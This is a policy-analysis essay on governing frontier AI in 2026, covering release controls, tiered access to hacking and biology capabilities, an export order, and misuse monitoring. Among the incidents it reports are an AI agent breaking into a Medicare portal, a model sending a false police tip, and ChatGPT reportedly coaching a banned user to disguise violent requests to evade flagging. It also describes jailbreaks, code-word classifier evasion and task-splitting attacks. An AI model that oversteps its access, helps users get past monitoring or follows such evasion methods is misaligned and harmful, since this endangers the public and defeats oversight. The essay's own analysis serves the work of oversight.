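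An ordinary licence has public criteria, and a company that is refused one can usually appeal. The administration, however, reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced that the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing for information about it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release any. Conner worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access, or hold back a model that competes with a company his family has invested in. The James Madison Institute has a similar fear about any regulatory choke point, whichever party is in office.

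Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework does not cover open-weight models. A policy adviser told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

Conner would keep the power to stop a release, but he wants Congress to grant it temporarily and subject it to public disclosure and court review. Anthropic has proposed a narrower power. Its draft bill would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*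 (2026). A government that has to show imminent mass harm may be unable to do so before release, when nobody has misused the model yet.

### Models that stay inside the company

Tests before release don't cover a model that a company never releases. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that both companies have found these models hard to control in internal tests. Such a model might help write the company's software or train its successor for months without any outside customers. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer ask officials to assess a model still in development, but doesn't require it to. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models.

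To check a company's own summary, an inspector would need to run the model, read the records of what it did on the company's systems and interview staff. Anthropic has said it plans to allow something like this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. They would also track how much of the company's research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its compute.

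METR has already done some of this work. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined non-public evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removal, so readers know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

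Anthropic's reason may be good, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help a careless competitor. A government inspector could read everything and publish little, as financial auditors do to protect trade secrets. A company also could not end a government inspection when the findings became inconvenient, as it can end a voluntary arrangement with METR.

Letting developers pay their evaluators creates another conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess developers periodically, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.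 A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluators and collecting their fees from the companies.

### What the companies reported, and when

Most of what the public knows about accidents with these models comes from what their developers chose to publish. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). These disclosures suggest that OpenAI is not trying to hide everything, but two incidents that year show how long outsiders can wait to learn what happened.

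In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

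Legal deadlines might not have helped much. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. These periods begin only when the company learns of the incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, so they would not have made Anthropic notice the false tip sooner. Neither event would clearly have qualified in California. SB 53 defines critical incidents mainly by death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe, and covers only models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Haiku, Anthropic's smallest class of model, is probably well below it. California's reports also go to a state emergency office, which might not have told anyone in Australia.

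A better rule would cover any unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, whatever the size of the model, and require the developer to tell both the victim and the regulator. It would also require the developer to keep records of what its agents do and review them promptly. A regulator could read every report from a dozen developers with a few dozen incidents each, whereas American banks overwhelm investigators with millions of defensive reports.

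Staff may know about a problem long before it appears in any report. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who warn the authorities, or managers who can act, about a catastrophic danger. An October 2026 dispute at OpenAI raised the harder question of what employees may tell an outside evaluator such as METR. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. They deny this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

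It is unclear from the public facts who is right. A company can legitimately forbid staff to share secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But evaluators depend on employees to point out what official documents omit, and the three researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. SB 53 may not have protected them, because it does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected disclosures. If lawmakers want outside evaluators to check providers, they could add accredited evaluators to that list and specify what employees may show them.

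## How can a provider decide who gets dangerous capabilities?

One of a provider's hardest decisions is whom to trust with a model's most dangerous abilities. A criminal and a hired security tester can send the same request, so the provider has to know something about the customer to tell them apart.

The leading providers now use tiered access, giving vetted users capabilities they withhold from the general public. The provider decides what to withhold, checks who the applicant is and what the work is for, and grants a level of access. It then has to keep checking, and withdraw access if something goes wrong.

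### What to withhold

In April 2026 Anthropic began by limiting an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect important software. It considered the model too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) before similar models reached the public or criminals, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Glasswing started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. On 2 June Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

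A company can vet 200 organisations one by one, but withholding the whole model from everyone else also kept them from using it for ordinary, harmless work.

On 9 June Anthropic released the next version under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, while only a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos. Classifiers check Fable's conversations for risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When they find one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that this happens in under 5% of sessions.

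The classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5's margin as much larger than that of any earlier launch. Many users complained. In the next version, Fable 5.1, the company let everyone search for vulnerabilities but still not write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, it expected this change to reduce interruptions in its coding tool by about 60% per session. Requests for penetration testing (trying to break into a system with the owner's permission) and professional biology research still go to the weaker Opus models. The new line is a reasonable compromise, though it could also help attackers, who have to find a flaw before they can exploit it.

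OpenAI sets different access requirements for each model. Its programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products with two tiers of access. GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests from users approved for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. Users need the higher tier, Daybreak Red, to get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, requires both Daybreak Red and a further approval.

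A provider can also keep the model to itself and hand over only the results. Since August 2026 Anthropic has used Mythos to run Claude Security, a service that scans a customer's own code. The customer receives a list of vulnerabilities with suggested repairs, but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. This suits a hospital that only wants its software fixed. It is less useful to a penetration tester, who has to improvise. A list of flaws could help an attacker who has stolen the code, so the provider still needs some confidence that the code belongs to the customer.

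### Checking the person

Applicants first have to prove who they are. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check their identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals should have a physical, government-issued photo ID and a phone that can take a live selfie. Photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs don't count. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. OpenAI also requires a government ID check for individuals, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

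An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and it gives investigators a starting point. It doesn't reveal what the person intends to do, and passing it doesn't guarantee approval. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI kept rejecting their personal application even though Persona had confirmed their identity. Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly for its programme. The researcher suspected a bug, and support staff reportedly had no way to escalate the case.

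### Checking the institution and the purpose

Anthropic's current programme for security professionals has three tiers, and applicants for the higher tiers have to prove more. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
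| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence besides identity | A description of the security work | Proof of an established testing team or business | Proof of authority to test such systems, and details of work that the middle tier blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of high demand | None |

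A penetration testing firm can qualify for the middle tier if it has a recognised accreditation or has recently been publicly credited with discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A patient criminal group could probably assemble most of these documents, but it would need a year and two certified people willing to be associated with the application.

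Anthropic also considers who else might gain the capability through a customer. It may turn down an organisation that a government could force to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, physical damage and attacks that knock a service offline. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also prohibits approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without authorisation. Neither company lets customers pass on their access freely. A security firm that wants to use Anthropic's programme for its clients needs a separate approval, and the clients may not prompt the model themselves.

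In April, while Anthropic was choosing a few dozen partners for Mythos Preview, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios described OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. By October, Anthropic was also taking applications from individuals, although its programme page doesn't list how many it has approved.

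OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* warns that its vetting checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and must work alongside the company's other safeguards. A certificate or client reference is evidence of what an applicant has done before, but it can't rule out a dishonest employee at an honest firm.

### Letting institutions vouch for biologists

In biology, providers rely more on the applicant's institution. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026. To qualify for access, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff on secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Only American companies could apply at first, but in September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations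 worldwide.

GPT-Rosalind also has tiers. Discovery covers everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. Research gives a limited set of organisations a newer model for more advanced work. Under OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the head of a laboratory at an American university can apply for the whole group, but approval doesn't cover every laboratory at the university. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop a comparable programme for Mythos and has enrolled the first participants.

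*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a more general system for biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins. It borrows from the know-your-customer rules for banks and has three tiers. First, a research institution vouches for its scientists and takes responsibility for vetting them. Second, the provider screens what the tool produces by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and trying to predict its function. Third, the provider monitors each scientist's behaviour over time for activity that doesn't fit their declared research. All three tiers apply to each user, unlike Anthropic's tiers, which are levels of access.

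One reason to start with the institution is that nobody can reliably predict from a new protein's sequence whether it will be dangerous. Comparing designs with known threats is also imperfect, as the MIT team's disguised influenza orders showed. A university, however, already knows its employees and supervises their laboratories. But it has little to lose by vouching for someone, so it would need a reason to be careful, such as the risk that a provider would suspend everyone there after one serious failure. A capable scientist without an institution would also have nobody to vouch for them.

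### After approval

An approval that was sound when granted can become unsafe if someone steals the account or an employee changes jobs. Both companies therefore limit what an approval does by itself. At most organisations, an administrator has to assign the access to particular people or projects. If an organisation on the Anthropic API exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. In OpenAI's coding app, the reduced safeguards are off by default, and even an approved user has to switch them on.

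Most recurring checks concern account security. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins even for its lowest tier. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to meet new security requirements, including a physical security key, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Biometric Update reported that members who didn't comply would return to standard access.

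A security key confirms who is logging in, but the provider has to look at how the customer uses the model to check that they are still doing the work described in their application. Anthropic normally stores the data of everyone in the programme to monitor for misuse, but it exempts some organisations with strict privacy arrangements. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation.

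*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, questioned the accountability of such schemes, asking who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse a rejected applicant has. Anthropic has since published fairly detailed criteria. A rejected applicant's main recourse is to apply again after seven days, and Anthropic will judge that application too.

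Tiered access also takes time to reach the people it is meant for. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still facing high refusal rates from the leading models. A company under attack can't wait two weeks for a provider to approve its testers, so more thorough vetting may delay some urgent defensive work.

### The order to exclude foreigners

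In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to sort its users by nationality, which the company had never planned to do. Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In effect, the Commerce Department now required a licence before any foreigner could use the models. The law firm HSF Kramer says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

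Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everyone that day, though customers could still use its older ones.

The order was apparently a response to a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government published no evidence against it when it issued the order.

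Location data would not have solved the problem, because the order covered a foreign student in Boston but not an American working in Paris. Identity checks would have helped only with the few customers who had completed them, and some of those might have used a driving licence, which usually doesn't establish citizenship. Companies were even harder to check. Anthropic could look up a firm's registration number, but that wouldn't show the nationality of each employee, or of the people using a product the firm had built on Claude.

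Even the Glasswing partners lost access. Anthropic had chosen them carefully, but as organisations rather than individual users, and large organisations employ foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Sending a model's weights to a company abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense, but someone who asks a hosted model a question receives the answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the Commerce Department had said that a company doesn't export anything merely by letting foreign customers use its computers over the internet.

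On the other side, an answer might itself contain technical knowledge that the law controls. American rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. That reasoning is stronger for an engineer who can open the model's files than for a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet.

The department may have tried to avoid the question. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the department's most likely authority. That law lets the department tell a company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. If the power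 covers activities as well as exports, officials might not have to show that a chat session is an export. But they would need to connect the session to weapons of mass destruction, and the reported concern was about software flaws.

RUSI quotes a different justification, that the models were "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That phrase comes from another part of the same law. The government did not publish its letter, so outsiders could not check which power it had used.

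Both Just Security and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* call the order unprecedented. Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but complied with it, and negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, challenged the order in court. The government lifted the controls within weeks, so Anthropic never had to test them in court.

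### How the models came back

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

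By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. It also started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores each technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could already do the same things.

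None of these changes would have let Anthropic exclude foreigners from Fable. The government had asked for control over who used the model, but it settled for better restrictions on what users could do with it.

Some observers expected the episode to drive customers towards open-weight models, which nobody can switch off remotely. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, who predicted that the episode would "push scale for Chinese open-source models". Shares in the Chinese developer Knowledge Atlas rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order, but the company had also just released a new model, so investors had another reason to buy.

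Gordon also reports that Chinese companies made the four most-used models that week on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. This is poor evidence for the prediction. The order came late on a Friday, after most of that week's use, and demand for Chinese models on the platform had already overtaken demand for American ones. Price is a likelier explanation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $50 for Fable 5. A proper test would follow customers who had relied on Fable and count how many still used an open-weight model after it returned.

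The immediate effect may be small, because the interruption lasted 19 days and customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or to another American company in the meantime. Japan, for instance, suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. The order may matter more to governments planning for the next decade, since they now know that Washington can cut them off from an American model overnight.

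Anthropic cut off all users within hours, but it could distinguish between them only by using information it already had. It later released Mythos 5.1 first to a set of vetted American organisations, while offering Fable 5.1 to everyone, because it could check a short list of organisations but not the whole public. To apply an order like June's precisely, a provider would need proof of citizenship from hundreds of millions of people before the order arrived. That proof would be of little use if the next order depended on something else, such as a user's employer.

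## How well can a provider spot misuse among its users?

Most users of a public model never go through this kind of vetting, so the provider has to judge them by what they type, which it does in stages. Classifiers check requests and answers while the model is still writing. The provider also stores many conversations for a while, which lets it look for patterns and link accounts that seem to belong to the same person. Employees read the most worrying conversations and can suspend an account or, in rare cases, contact the police. Each stage covers far fewer conversations than the last but costs much more per conversation.

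### What a classifier catches and what it costs

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for an Anthropic classifier system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked requests and answers separately. Attackers got past it by having the model answer in code words, which looked harmless without the request. The new version checks the request and answer together.

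While the model writes, a probe keeps a running score of how dangerous the exchange looks. The probe is a simple formula that uses numbers the model has already computed to produce its answer, so it adds almost no cost. It averages its score over a stretch of text, which keeps one alarming word from setting it off. If the score gets too high, a small language model trained for this purpose reads the exchange as well. The system then calculates

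final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and blocks the rest of the answer if the result is above a set limit.

The team tried this system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. The first version, from 2025, refused 0.38% of requests and needed 23% more computing power than the model alone. The new system uses 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation. If that generation used about as much as the 2025 version, checking every request now adds less than 1% to the computing power needed to run the model.

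The 0.05% includes any requests that the system was right to stop, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. Their share was probably close to that, because very few people seriously ask a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon.

Misses are harder to measure because nobody knows how many dangerous requests went unnoticed. Anthropic therefore offered outsiders rewards for breaking the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one technique that got fairly detailed answers to most of the eight test questions, but none that worked on all eight. In a separate test with roughly 7,000 recorded attacks, about 1.4% succeeded against the probe alone.

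These are good results, but a well-funded group could spend much longer than 1,700 hours. Experts outside the reward programme found techniques that worked universally against an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

A criminal who disguises a request to get past the classifier may also get worse advice from the model. When the researchers disguised the questions and answers in a hard science test the way attackers do, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. But the gap between the two lower scores suggests that some disguises reduce the model's accuracy much less than others, and attackers will look for those.

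The error rates for weapons questions probably don't carry over to hacking, because programmers often discuss security flaws at work, while few people discuss nerve agents there. Claude Fable 5's classifiers, which also cover hacking, are triggered in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the one for weapons questions, but the difference is large enough to suggest that hacking is much harder to separate from legitimate work.

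### Three hundred dangerous requests among three billion

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a provider handles 3 billion requests a day, of which 300 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. A second review then keeps 90% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones. These numbers are illustrative, although the 0.05% matches Anthropic's trial.

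| | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent in one day | 300 | About 3 billion |
| Flagged by the classifier | 285 | About 1.5 million |
| Still flagged after the second review | About 257 | About 1,500 |

After the first stage, only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. If an employee spent five minutes on each alarm, the provider would need more than 15,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. That is more than the 13,000 staff that eight Dutch banks employ to look for money laundering.

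About one in seven of the alarms left after the second review is real. A staff of roughly 110 could check all the remaining alarms, spending half an hour on each, and a large company can easily afford that. The second review would have to be mostly automated, probably with a more capable and expensive model than the one used in the first.

The outcome depends heavily on how well the second review filters out false alarms. If it let through 1% of them instead of 0.1%, employees would have to review 15,000 harmless conversations a day, and fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real. At either rate, about 43 dangerous requests a day would go undetected.

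The provider's response to an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. A wrongly refused answer is only a nuisance, so a provider can refuse automatically after one flag. It could not reasonably suspend users after one flag, because that would suspend 1.5 million innocent users a day. At this error rate, someone who sends ten harmless requests a day will set off about two false alarms a year, so a single flag is very weak evidence of misuse. Several flags are stronger evidence, but a toxicologist or a crime novelist could set off dozens without doing anything wrong.

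### Logs, linked accounts and divided projects

A provider needs records to notice that the same person keeps triggering misuse alerts. OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). Some customers can get approval to have their content left out of these logs, or not stored by OpenAI at all, which is called zero data retention.

A law firm or a hospital has good reasons to want a provider to promise not to store its requests. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but if an employee starts to look suspicious in March, it can't go back and read what that employee asked in February. The promise would also benefit a criminal who joined such a company or stole a password from it.

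Records matter most when someone divides a harmful project into tasks that each look like ordinary work. A classifier that checks one task at a time may flag none of them. Anthropic reported such a case in November 2025. Hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic believed they worked for the Chinese state. They gave Claude small tasks without explaining the purpose, and told it they were a security firm testing defences and that it was working for them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

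Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days working out how far the attack went, banning accounts as it found them, and informing victims and the authorities. By then the hackers had broken into a few of their targets. This was a success for monitoring because Anthropic probably stopped further break-ins, but the safeguards on individual requests had failed.

An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demand ransoms. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a new classifier to detect that kind of activity.

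Threat reports show that providers catch some serious attackers. They can't show what share, because a company can only report the attacks it noticed, and it chooses which of those to publish. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Outside testers could better estimate the share caught by running realistic but harmless campaigns, each divided into small tasks, and counting how many the provider detects.

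A determined attacker can also spread a project over several developers and cloud services, so that none of them has the whole record. Similarly, if a deployer's coding tool sends all its customers' requests through one API account, the requests of a thousand people may look to the provider like those of a single customer, and only the deployer can tell which person is behaving strangely. Companies could share warnings about suspicious users, but sharing conversations would expose many innocent people's secrets to more companies.

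Banned users can return under a new name. A provider can look for payment details, devices or writing habits that match a banned account, but innocent people may share a computer or office network with a banned user. Identity checks would make accounts easier to link, but everyone would lose their anonymity.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari lists 20 ways of controlling models while people use them, including tracing requests to an account, filtering answers, limiting how much one customer can use a model, and shutting down a customer's access. For fifteen of these, at least one large provider already uses the underlying technology. A government that wanted providers to keep logs or filter answers would not have to wait for new inventions.

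Having the technology does not guarantee that a mechanism will be adequate, however. Ansari also rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of capability and four roles: the developer, the organisation that runs the model for others, the ordinary user, and someone who modifies the model. The filters on answers were adequate against only two. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. It controls the machines, so it could falsify the logs or switch off the filters.

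Three of the five mechanisms without commercial foundations would give outsiders technical proof of what happened on the provider's machines, such as which model produced a particular answer. Ansari expects the one that uses sealed-off hardware to be ready in two or three years, and the other two to need perhaps five to ten years of research. Until then, regulators will have to rely on inspectors and whistleblowers to learn whether a provider's logs are complete.

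The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater reviewed seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. That is reasonable agreement for a small sample, but the count of fifteen could easily shift by one or two.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account more than seven months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother, her 11-year-old brother, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She then shot herself.

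In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that staff reviewed it and banned it for breaking the rules. Staff also considered telling the police but decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed soon after the shooting that staff had considered a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police.

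The classifier and the reviewers had therefore worked as intended up to the last step. But the ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public.

In September, the American magazine Mother Jones published more details in an article by Mark Follman, who had reviewed large parts of the conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. The attacker told ChatGPT about the ban. ChatGPT explained why the earlier content had been flagged, and suggested presenting violent material as fictional or hypothetical to avoid being flagged again. It sometimes refused requests about attacks, but repeating or slightly rewording them often worked.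 On the day of the shooting, the attacker asked what times school shootings happen.

If Follman's account is right, OpenAI's model was helping a banned user evade OpenAI's monitoring. A user who asks how to avoid being flagged again, and mentions an earlier ban for violence, would seem easy for a classifier to catch. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, so the public doesn't know whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

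Nobody can say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have learned about disturbing conversations, perhaps with no named target or date, many months before the attack. They might have found a reason to act, or visited once and left. The second account could have given them a stronger and more recent warning.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to report them, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report the account it banned in June 2025. The looser criteria will also lead it to report more people who would never have hurt anyone. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of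 the thresholds its automated systems use.

### Should providers have to tell the police?

OpenAI had no legal duty to report the account when it made its decision. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* objected that an American company had made the decision alone and that no Canadian regulator had the power to examine it. The centre wanted Canada to bring chatbots under its planned online safety law immediately.

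Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposed this in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2026). He argued that a conversation with a chatbot has no audience, so it resembles a private message or a web search more than a social media post. The earlier online harms bill had exempted private messages and said that companies need not search for harmful content. A duty to find dangerous users would require companies to analyse private conversations, and a duty to report those users quickly would encourage companies to report too many. Geist preferred a law that made companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

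The comparison with private messages is strong on privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, and some may stop if they believe the police could read what they write. Those who stop could include people with violent fantasies who would benefit from being talked out of them.

It is also weaker because someone who receives a threatening text message can call the police, but a conversation with a chatbot has no human recipient. In this case, OpenAI's reviewers may have been the only people who knew what the attacker was writing. OpenAI was already scanning conversations and reading some of them, so a duty to report what its staff had found would not have required new monitoring.

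The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, introduced on 10 June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Commission to audit social media and chatbot services and penalise those that break the rules. Its approach to police reporting is close to what Geist proposed. Chatbot services would have to publish their criteria, "if any", for telling the police about a risk of death or serious injury, along with statistics on how often they do so, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). A company with no criteria could apparently say so. The bill doesn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content.

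If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a separate rule requires the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this rule as almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

The rule is hard to reconcile with the promise not to require searches, because a chatbot can't interrupt such a conversation unless some system recognises it. That system could run automatically and leave no record, which would intrude much less than having staff read the conversation. But the rule depends on an expressed intention, so a user who presents everything as fiction, as ChatGPT reportedly suggested the attacker do, might never trigger it.

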